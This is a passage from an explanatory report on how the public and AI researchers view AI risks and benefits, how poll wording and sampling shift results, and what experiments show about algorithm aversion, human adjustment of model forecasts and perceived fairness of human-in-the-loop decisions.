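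A larger survey, by a team at University College London, found that researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers from around the world in June and July 2024 and compared some of their answers with those of the British public in 2023. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when both groups picked likely harms from a list, each group's three most common choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

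The researchers were also less concerned than the British public about whether an AI system can explain its decisions. Researchers may be willing to trade explanations against accuracy, but people affected by a decision, like the Dutch parents whose files a model selected without a stated reason, may need an explanation to contest the result.

### How far experts differ among themselves

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. No topic dominated. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Bias accounted for 4.5%, and existential risk, which covers human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, for 3.4%. One researcher set aside "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", naming HAL and Skynet, and worried instead about people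 using much less clever AI for their own benefit.

The team presents the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to public debate. It is a useful one, but the team asked for people's single greatest worry, so the other 97% may include many who take the danger seriously and worry more about something else. The result also depends on the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate topics. Together with existential risk, they come to about 10% at most, since one answer could count under several topics. That is still a small minority, but roughly as many as named malicious use.

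Just over half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias.

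People at the leading companies sound more alarmed about the pace of AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some from universities. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers thought AI might improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The 25 were chosen for their prominence and cannot represent the whole field, but they are closer to the most advanced systems than most of the people in the London survey, three-quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

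The newest survey suggests that alarm now extends well beyond a small group. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is not directly comparable with the 3.4% of 2024 because the two figures come from different questions, and a researcher can want a slower pace because of misinformation or lost jobs. The surveys therefore cannot show how much opinion shifted in two years, even if events gave researchers reason to change their minds.

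Researchers and the public have fairly similar views on whether to slow AI development. In September, 47% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that US companies should slow down, and 30% that they should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two polls may differ on stopping because Quinnipiac asked about stopping only until a safety check, which is a milder proposal than stopping for good.

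An earlier series of surveys did much to establish the idea that AI researchers themselves fear extinction. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. These figures imply a wide split, because half of the researchers answered 5% or less and the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

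O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. Even if the sample was excellent, the median of 5% summarises guesses about an unprecedented event. It is best read as evidence that many researchers did not dismiss the possibility in 2023, when the survey was run three years ago.

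The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording of the question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a close version of Grace's question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the researchers, but people who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical of the public.

### How wording and sampling move the figures

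Pollsters get very different results on whether AI is good or bad, mainly because they offer different answers.

| Poll (2026) | AI's effect on | Harmful | Middle answer | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Your day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| YouGov, March–April | Your own life | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| YouGov, same poll | Society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Gallup | Society | 39% | 52% | 9% |

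Quinnipiac and YouGov asked similar questions within two weeks of each other. Nearly the same share of people expected good in both polls, but 55% expected harm in one and 28% in the other. Many people with mixed or weak feelings seem to choose harm when a poll offers no middle option. But only one poll used telephone interviews, and the other did not offer "more harm than good" as an answer, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference.

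The wording of the middle answer can also affect how many people choose it. YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose when asked about society. Gallup offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which probably describes what many people believe, and a majority chose it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which surveyed a panel recruited by random sampling, also offered "equal". In February and March, 42% expected a negative effect, 32% an equal one and 17% a positive one. Someone could therefore cite a respectable poll to support the claim that most Americans think AI is harmful, or the claim that most do not.

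Naming a particular harm raises concern about it. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment. When the same survey asked whether AI would increase bias, reduce it or make no difference, the largest group, 39%, were unsure. Many people were evidently concerned about bias without being sure that AI would increase it. This is reasonable, but it means that the 75% figure does not measure how many people think lending algorithms are biased.

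About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and this finding holds across differently worded questions. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, with 19% content with the pace and 16% not sure. In October, the Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. YouGov (2026) asked two versions of the question in polls three weeks apart in May and found 71% on one and a somewhat lower figure on the other.

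Experts' answers, like the public's, depend on how questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing a question differently can produce substantially different forecasts. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

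Sampling is a separate source of error. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, so statisticians can calculate how far chance is likely to shift a result. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error is at most about 0.98/√n, or 2.6 points for the 1,397 people in the March poll. Quinnipiac reports 3.3 points because it also accounts for how it weights the answers, which makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people.

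The same formula would give 1.4 points for the 5,154 people in the Rutgers survey, but it does not apply because the polling company filled quotas for age, race and other characteristics from people it could reach online. If those people are unusually comfortable with technology, surveying more of them does not remove the bias, and weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. A comparison with Quinnipiac's random sample is reassuring about one of the most likely distortions, too many AI users. In the Rutgers survey 72% had used a major AI tool, and in Quinnipiac's sample 27% volunteered that they had never used one, so the two samples contain almost the same share of users.

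Experts are harder to survey than the public because no complete list of them exists. The London team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and got usable answers from about 4% of them. Nobody knows whether the other 96% were any more or less worried than those who answered.

### Stated concern and actual behaviour

People's use of AI does not closely follow their opinions of it. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%, according to Rutgers. Half of all adults were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. If worry kept people from using AI, the share of daily users who were worried would be much lower.

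People can use AI without trusting it much. Quinnipiac's experts call it a contradiction that 51% of Americans use AI to research topics while only 21% trust its information most or almost all of the time, but someone who checks an AI's answer before acting on it relies on it only a little and can stop whenever they like. Others may use AI without trusting it because their job requires it, as 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said theirs does.

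Using AI is also different from being subject to its decisions. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice, as 20% of Americans had done by March, can ignore the advice, whereas a prisoner cannot ignore a parole score. The growth in use is therefore weak evidence that people are coming to accept AI in decisions about them, just as their stated worry is weak evidence that they would refuse it.

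Rutgers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected if everyone had guessed on every statement. Daily users of AI scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Many people have opinions about systems they cannot describe, and those opinions may change when a bank or hospital shows them a particular system.

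Survey respondents also don't have to live with their choices. The 81% who wanted both a human and an AI to read their scans did not have to pay for the second reader or wait three weeks for an appointment. The interviewers did not ask them what should happen if the two disagreed and the doctor wanted to overrule the more accurate machine.

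## Experiments on choosing between a person and an algorithm

Unlike polls, experiments can tie people's earnings to the accuracy of the option they choose. In one design, participants forecast real outcomes and then bet money on either a person's forecasts or an algorithm's. Some participants, chosen at random, see how well the algorithm performs before they bet. If their bets differ from the others' by more than chance would explain, seeing the algorithm's performance must have caused the difference.

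### Betting after seeing the mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments of this kind and made the term popular. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read real data about former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful each had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

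The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. It was therefore wrong more than eight times out of ten, but still more accurate than the participants. Those who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

The model had a bigger advantage in the largest experiment, in which researchers asked 1,036 people online to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average and the people by 8.3. Each participant then bet on a single forecast for up to a dollar. *Reproducing the original findings*, a later reanalysis of the raw data, matches the original paper's results and gives the counts behind this table.

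| What people saw before betting | People | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own results | 261 | 60% |
| The model's results | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of people who bet on it from 57% to 43% overall. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people less willing to rely on their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, though in one smaller airline experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

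Pride in one's own judgment only partly explains why people avoid the model. In another experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. They bet on the model more often than people who chose between it and their own forecasts, but those who had seen its mistakes were still less likely to bet on it.

Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving. Someone who picks a slow route to work isn't much bothered, but loses confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person err lowered confidence in the person in only one.

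Some of that lost confidence was justified. Participants in the airline task who had not seen the model's results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got only six right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was still far too many. But correcting an overestimate does not explain why people bet on a worse forecaster. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

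News reports on scandals such as Robodebt show the public an algorithm's errors, usually without showing how often officials make mistakes in similar cases. These experiments suggest that even a fair comparison might not restore confidence. However, the participants judged the same model they had seen, so the results cannot show that one algorithm's failure makes people distrust others.

### The same advice with a different label

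Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looked like the opposite. Participants estimated something, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier participants' estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

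weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to this estimate if it came from an algorithm, and 30% if it came from people. Participants also moved further towards the algorithm's advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected people to move further towards human advice, by 14 percentage points.

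The two sets of experiments differ in three main ways. Dietvorst and colleagues let some people see the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy. Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model outright, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the algorithm and their own judgment, while Logg's compared two outside sources of advice.

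Logg and colleagues tested the last difference by reusing the airline task without showing anyone the model's results. When choosing between the model and another participant, 88% of people bet on the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Much of people's apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in their own judgment. The results are also compatible with the 2015 experiments, where people who had not seen the model perform were evenly split or slightly favoured it.

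People also ignore a lot of good advice, whatever its source. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues compared advice from one randomly chosen person with the average of 314 people's estimates, which they called an algorithm. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm (34%) than to the person (24%), but they should have given the algorithm nearly 100% and the person about 50%.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that 45.1% of a sample of the American public and 44.4% of a sample from West Point, the US military academy, rejected correct advice from an algorithm. Both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The paper calls these rejections algorithm aversion, but acknowledges that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Because no group received the same advice from a person, these rates don't establish that people rejected the advice because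 it came from an algorithm.

Logg's experiments are also limited because the human advice usually came from ordinary participants, whereas outside the laboratory the alternative to an algorithm is often a doctor, a judge or a parole board. Professionals may respond to advice differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals the same questions as 301 members of the public, and the professionals largely ignored advice, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, members of the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence about professionals in general.

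### Why people might refuse

Researchers have proposed several reasons for algorithm aversion, which imply different remedies.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argued that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a joke, than with tasks that seem measurable, such as choosing a share. When they made the same task seem more objective, people trusted algorithms with it more and used them more, which suggests that the impression matters. But Logg's participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's even when predicting romantic attraction, so a task can be very subjective without producing aversion.

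Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed that patients fear a machine will overlook what is unique about them. The researchers offered business students a free stress assessment, telling some that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would. They told both groups that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% of those offered the doctor signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. In later experiments, the resistance to the computer disappeared when the researchers described its care as personalised, or when the patient was somebody else. One of the main remedies listed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) is to describe an algorithm as attentive to individual characteristics.

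The students saw equal accuracy figures for the computer and the human provider, so they could have rejected the computer without thinking it was less accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer AI if it is better than the human provider. The two findings are compatible because people may value personal attention but give it up for a large enough gain in accuracy.

The moral objection is harder to overcome with better predictions. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people objected to machines making moral decisions, including life-and-death ones, in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. In two of the nine experiments, participants still objected after learning that the machine's decision had turned out well. More accurate predictions would not persuade someone who thinks that sending a person to prison requires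 understanding what prison is like.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) suggest a simpler reason, which fits the betting experiments well. In seven experiments, they found that people avoid algorithms because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also rated people as better at learning from mistakes. The assumption is wrong about many systems but roughly right about a parole score with fixed weights, which will repeat an error until someone refits it. A parole board can learn from its decisions, but only by seeing what people do after it releases them.

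### Averages over hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Here a negative d means people judged the AI less favourably than the person.

Suppose one randomly chosen person rates the AI and another rates the human. If ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread, the gap between the two ratings has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the AI gets the higher rating is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it is 50% when d = 0.

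*AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Its theory is that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a person and the decision does not seem to need personal treatment. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27, which gives the AI a 58% chance of the higher rating. Everywhere else, d was −0.50 and the chance was 36%. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. The theory clearly predicts aversion to AI in parole decisions, since most Americans in YouGov's spring poll thought AI worse than professionals at judging court cases, and prisoners have strong reasons to want individual attention.

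The theory holds up in several checks in the online supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation*. When the team left out eight extreme results, people still preferred humans where AI seemed capable but personal treatment seemed necessary (d = −0.43). The results fit the theory less well when the team used a different dividing line between high and low ratings. Aversion was then strongest where AI seemed less capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (−0.70). It was weaker where AI seemed less capable and personal treatment seemed necessary (−0.40), so the effects of the two conditions do not simply add together. The analysis also compares different tasks from different studies, and a task that calls for personal treatment may differ from fraud detection in many other ways.

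The other large review, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*. It covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds an average d of −0.21, which means the AI has a 44% chance of getting the higher rating. People therefore prefer humans on average, but only slightly. The detailed results, published online as *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS*, show how much the effects vary around that average.

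| Comparison | d | Chance that the AI gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| All 440 effects | −0.21 | 44% |
| Legal matters and public safety | −0.45 | 38% |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 39% |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 45% |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 47% |
| AI against a human expert | −0.27 | 42% |
| AI against a non-expert | 0.01 | 50% |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 | 35% |
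| AI performs equally well | −0.23 | 44% |
| AI performs better | −0.11 | 47% |

The rows about experts help explain the dispute over Logg's results. On average, people don't prefer another layperson to AI, but they do prefer an expert. This preference is sensible if they know nothing else about the expert or the AI, since a doctor's training is some evidence of skill.

Results vary much more between individual studies than between the rows of the table. The team estimates that a new study would usually find a d between −1.20 and 0.78, meaning the AI would have between a 20% and a 71% chance of getting the higher rating. A hospital that wants to know how its patients would react to a particular system can learn little from the overall average.

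A third review, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), combined 287 effects from 61 publications and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The three teams searched much of the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate sets of data would be.

### What makes the preference stronger or weaker

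People who must act on advice seem to care more about its source than people who only evaluate it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but the source made no significant difference when they judged the advice as bystanders. For example, people may rate an AI's health plan as highly as a person's but be less likely to adopt it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Polls mostly question bystanders, so they could underestimate how strongly a patient would object to AI advice.

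It is unclear whether people react worse to AI when the stakes are higher. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.28 for high-stakes tasks and −0.17 for low-stakes ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The subject of the decision seems to matter more. People reacted significantly worse to AI in legal matters and public safety than in operations and management, but the legal figure comes from only 28 effects.

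Aversion was much weaker in recent experiments, with an average d of −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. The recent average was almost exactly zero when researchers asked how competent the AI was, but it was still negative for people's feelings about AI (−0.17) and their behaviour towards it (−0.19). Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, from the business school where Valenzuela works, describes a steady decline in resistance, especially after 2022.

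That trend appears to conflict with polls in which more Americans were angry about AI in 2026 than in 2024. One explanation is that people can think AI does a task about as well as a person and still dislike its effect on society. Researchers may also have changed the tasks they study. The review's studies were all published by the end of 2023, so they don't cover reactions to the AI agent incidents of 2026.

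Putting money at stake does not reliably change the result. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.16 in studies that rewarded people according to their choices and −0.22 in the rest. This suggests less aversion when choices have consequences, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in stated attitudes than in behaviour, which suggests the opposite. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict how they used the advice.

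Both large reviews found that people judge AI less favorably when they judge it alongside a human. In the marketing review, the effect size (d) was −0.38 in such studies and −0.19 in studies where different people judged the AI and the human. This may matter when a government proposes to replace officials with a score, because the proposal encourages people to compare the two directly.

The reviews contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, and MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant robots as an example. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots, at −0.83, but based this on only 13 effects. These findings about physical robots offer little evidence about attitudes towards software such as a parole-scoring algorithm.

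### Newer experiments

Recent experiments have often found no general aversion to algorithms. Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments, with 841 participants in total, in which people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for decisions about money or romance. The options differed in how good the results would be and how much control participants would keep. Participants considered both factors, weighted them differently for money than for romance, and showed little dislike of algorithms as such.

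Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to mark answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect. Some learned that the answers came from human economists, others that they came from AI chatbots. The preregistered experiment found no sign that participants favoured the economists. However, participants were marking others' answers rather than accepting a decision about themselves, and one would expect the least aversion among such bystanders.

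Unlike the 2015 test, neither experiment had people bet after seeing an algorithm's mistakes. The two experiments are therefore evidence against a default dislike of algorithms, but they don't test the finding that people forgive algorithms less readily.

### Mistakes and reasonable demands

Antoniou's paper also offers a way to separate two kinds of aversion. In its model, someone judging a piece of work combines what they can see of its quality, s, with their prior belief, μ, about the average quality of work from that kind of source:

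expected quality = (a × μ + b × s) / (a + b).

Here a and b measure how precise the prior belief and the visible evidence are. The person approves the work if its expected quality is at least c, which stands for any dislike they have of approving work from that source. Someone averse to algorithms may have a lower μ for algorithms than for people, or a higher c. As the visible evidence becomes more precise, b grows and μ hardly matters, so any aversion that disappears was due to a belief about ability and the rest is due to dislike.

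A belief about ability can be mistaken. The airline bettors wanted only accuracy, and betting on the model would have earned them 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves. Choosing their own forecast was an error for those who had already seen the model beat them.

Few people outside a laboratory can compare an algorithm's record with a person's. A job applicant, for example, does not normally see how a hiring tool has performed against a recruiter. Many participants in experiments don't see such a comparison either. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 275 of the 440 effects have no recorded comparison of how well the AI and the human performed. Only 35 come from comparisons in which the AI was better, and their average of −0.11 is not clearly different from zero. Most of the aversion these reviews report is therefore a general preference for humans, which has not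 been shown to be a preference for the worse judge. Qin and colleagues' −0.50 also includes tasks for which AI seemed less capable, where choosing the person may be sensible.

People who fear being overlooked by an algorithm may also be claiming that it is less accurate. If good conduct in prison, like Calvin Alexander's in Louisiana, helps predict whether a man will reoffend, a risk score that omits it leaves out relevant information. Analysts can test this by adding conduct to the score and checking whether the predictions improve. If they don't, a parole board that relies on conduct will feel fairer to the prisoner but predict no better.

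People may have other reasons to demand a human, which would remain even if the algorithm were proven more accurate. A defendant may want someone to listen, give reasons and answer for the decision, a wish close to Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges. A patient who insists on a less accurate doctor bears most of the risk, but others bear it when the public insists on a less accurate parole board.

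People may be able to have both an algorithm's accuracy and a human judge. In the marketing review, the average effect was −0.28, in favor of humans, when the AI had extensive autonomy, and a negligible −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

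## Experiments on adding a person to an algorithmic decision

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on adjustable forecasts, participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's, with money at stake. They chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. Being allowed to make very limited changes was enough, so people seemed to want some control over the forecast rather than as much as possible.

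An employer could use this finding to persuade staff to follow a good model. But staff who can change the model's forecasts can also make them worse, depending on which ones they change.

### What users do with the power to adjust

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used a task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Their participants, mostly students in Zurich, read short profiles of real American high school students and forecast each one's percentile rank in a national maths test. Each profile had nine items, such as the student's favourite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person.

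The researchers selected human estimates that were all within two percentiles of the model's. They told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, so nobody had reason to think one was more accurate. Of the 292 participants, 108 had to submit whatever estimate they received, and 184 could change it as much as they liked.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates and 73% of the time when they could. Those who could change the estimates had a higher average error (18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4) but were more confident in the estimates (48 compared with 41 on a scale of 0 to 100).

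These participants changed 63% of the estimates, even though the form had the number already filled in, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they corrected the worst estimates less often than the others, and by less. Sele and Chugunova defined a large error as at least 26 percentiles, which covered the worst quarter of the estimates. Participants adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they moved the worst estimates by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

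Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake". That describes the result fairly, but the participants had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same nine items that the model used and never learned how accurate any forecast had been. They couldn't tell from a student's profile whether that student would do far better than it suggested. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a parole board member who has met the prisoner, has information that the model lacks. The experiment is therefore strongest as a warning about reviewers who have only the information given to the model.

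Whether greater use is worth some lost accuracy depends on what people would do without the algorithm. If a share u of people use a model with an average error of A, and the rest use an alternative with an average error of E, then

overall error = u × A + (1 − u) × E.

With Sele and Chugunova's figures, 66% of people would use a fixed model with an error of 17.4, and 73% would use an adjustable one with an error of 18.0. The adjustable model gives a lower overall error only if E, the error of the alternative, is above about 23.7. In their experiment, the alternative was designed to be as accurate as the model, so higher use could not make up for the bad adjustments. If permission to adjust raised use from 50% to 80% instead, the adjustable model would be better whenever E was above 19. This may explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did better with an adjustable model. Permission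 to adjust persuaded many of them to use the model, and those who did not use it relied on their own forecasts.

An institution could also limit the damage by allowing only small adjustments, since people value even those. But a reviewer who can move a forecast by only a few percentiles cannot fully correct one that is off by 26.

### How much human involvement seems fair

People subject to an algorithmic decision usually cannot adjust it, and neither can citizens who have no case before the system. Researchers therefore tend to ask both groups about perceived procedural fairness, meaning how fair they think the decision process was, apart from its outcome. They usually use vignette experiments, in which participants judge short descriptions of cases with randomly varied details.

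Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, had 1,598 Americans read about three public decisions: whether the police should search everybody in a small area for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where an immigration officer should place a refugee. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

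| Procedure | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A person decides, using an algorithm and always doing a full analysis too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A person can decide but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm decides and nobody can overrule it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

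People rated the algorithm with a full human analysis highest, which fits the polls in which most people want both. They rated the algorithm alone lowest, 0.56 points below that but still above the midpoint of 4. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55, as the researchers assumed in their sensitivity check, the difference is a Cohen's d of about 0.36. A randomly chosen person who read about the most popular procedure would then have a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than one who read about the least popular.

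An official who usually follows the algorithm seemed about as fair as one who works without an algorithm. Governments may find this convenient, because occasional review costs much less than a full analysis of every case. But occasional review raised the algorithm's overall rating by only 0.2 points, and the gains for policing and refugee placement, taken separately, were too small to distinguish from chance.

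Who the person was also mattered. A police officer deciding alone scored no higher than an algorithm alone, while a school admissions board scored clearly higher. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The board may also have scored higher because it was a group.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited people from a website for paid online tasks, and 63% of them were men. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, used a better sample, a panel drawn at random from the German population. They analysed fairness ratings from 3,930 people. The cases concerned banks, employers, early release from prison and employment agencies. In each case a computer program made the decision, recommended one to a person, or only supplied information to a person who decided.

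On average, German respondents in the study by Kern and colleagues rated a human decision based on a program's recommendation about as fair as a mainly human decision. They rated both as fairer than a decision by the program alone. The preference for a person was especially strong for decisions about jobs and early release from prison. For decisions by banks, respondents found a human decision with a program's recommendation somewhat fairer than a mainly human one. The study did not include a decision made without any computer, so it did not test whether people would prefer to have no algorithm at all.

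The fairness rankings of the procedures were more similar across the two studies than the ratings themselves. The Americans' ratings were mostly favourable, while the Germans chose "not at all fair" or "a little fair" more often than the two higher answers. The questions and scales differed, so this is weak evidence of a national difference.

Some experiments have found no benefit from adding a person. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes two in which people saw no significant difference in fairness between full automation and automation under human supervision. In one, the person supervised every decision, and in the other, only those in which the AI had low confidence. People may think supervision involves less than the full analysis of every case that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described. If so, announcing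 a human in the loop will not by itself make a system seem fair, because people also consider what the human does.

### When the result looks biased

*Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a person's involvement matters most when something seems to have gone wrong. The 170 participants, most of them psychology students, acted as personnel managers. They received a shortlist of 12 applicants from a pool of 52 men and 51 women, and were told that a personnel employee, an automated system or the two together had drawn it up. Some shortlists were half women and others were mostly men, although every applicant met the job requirements.

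Participants trusted the hybrid about as much as the employee, and trusted both more than the automated system. The difference between the hybrid and the automated system was d = 0.73, which means the hybrid had a 70% chance of getting the higher rating. A second experiment, with 154 participants, concerned staff bonuses. The researchers expected people to prefer the automated system for this decision because clear rules can determine who gets a bonus, but participants again trusted it less than the employee.

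The mostly male lists lowered trust by about half a point on a five-point scale in both experiments, and the researchers found no sign that the size of the drop depended on who produced the list. Adding a person raised trust in general but did not detectably reduce the loss of trust when the result looked unfair. The experiments had only about 50 or 60 people for each source, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

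Participants trusted the automated system less, but this did not measurably affect how often they rejected its lists. In the first experiment, they rejected 36% of the employee's lists, 39% of the system's and 37% of the hybrid's, differences that chance could explain. In both experiments, they trusted the mostly male lists less than the balanced ones and rejected them more often.

### What a person is worth beside accuracy and an appeal

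In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two options, each with several features that researchers vary randomly and independently. Participants have to weigh the features against each other, whereas people rating fairness can give high marks to every desirable feature. Researchers then compare how often participants chose options with and without a given feature. Because the other features average out, the difference measures how much that feature raised an option's chance of being chosen.

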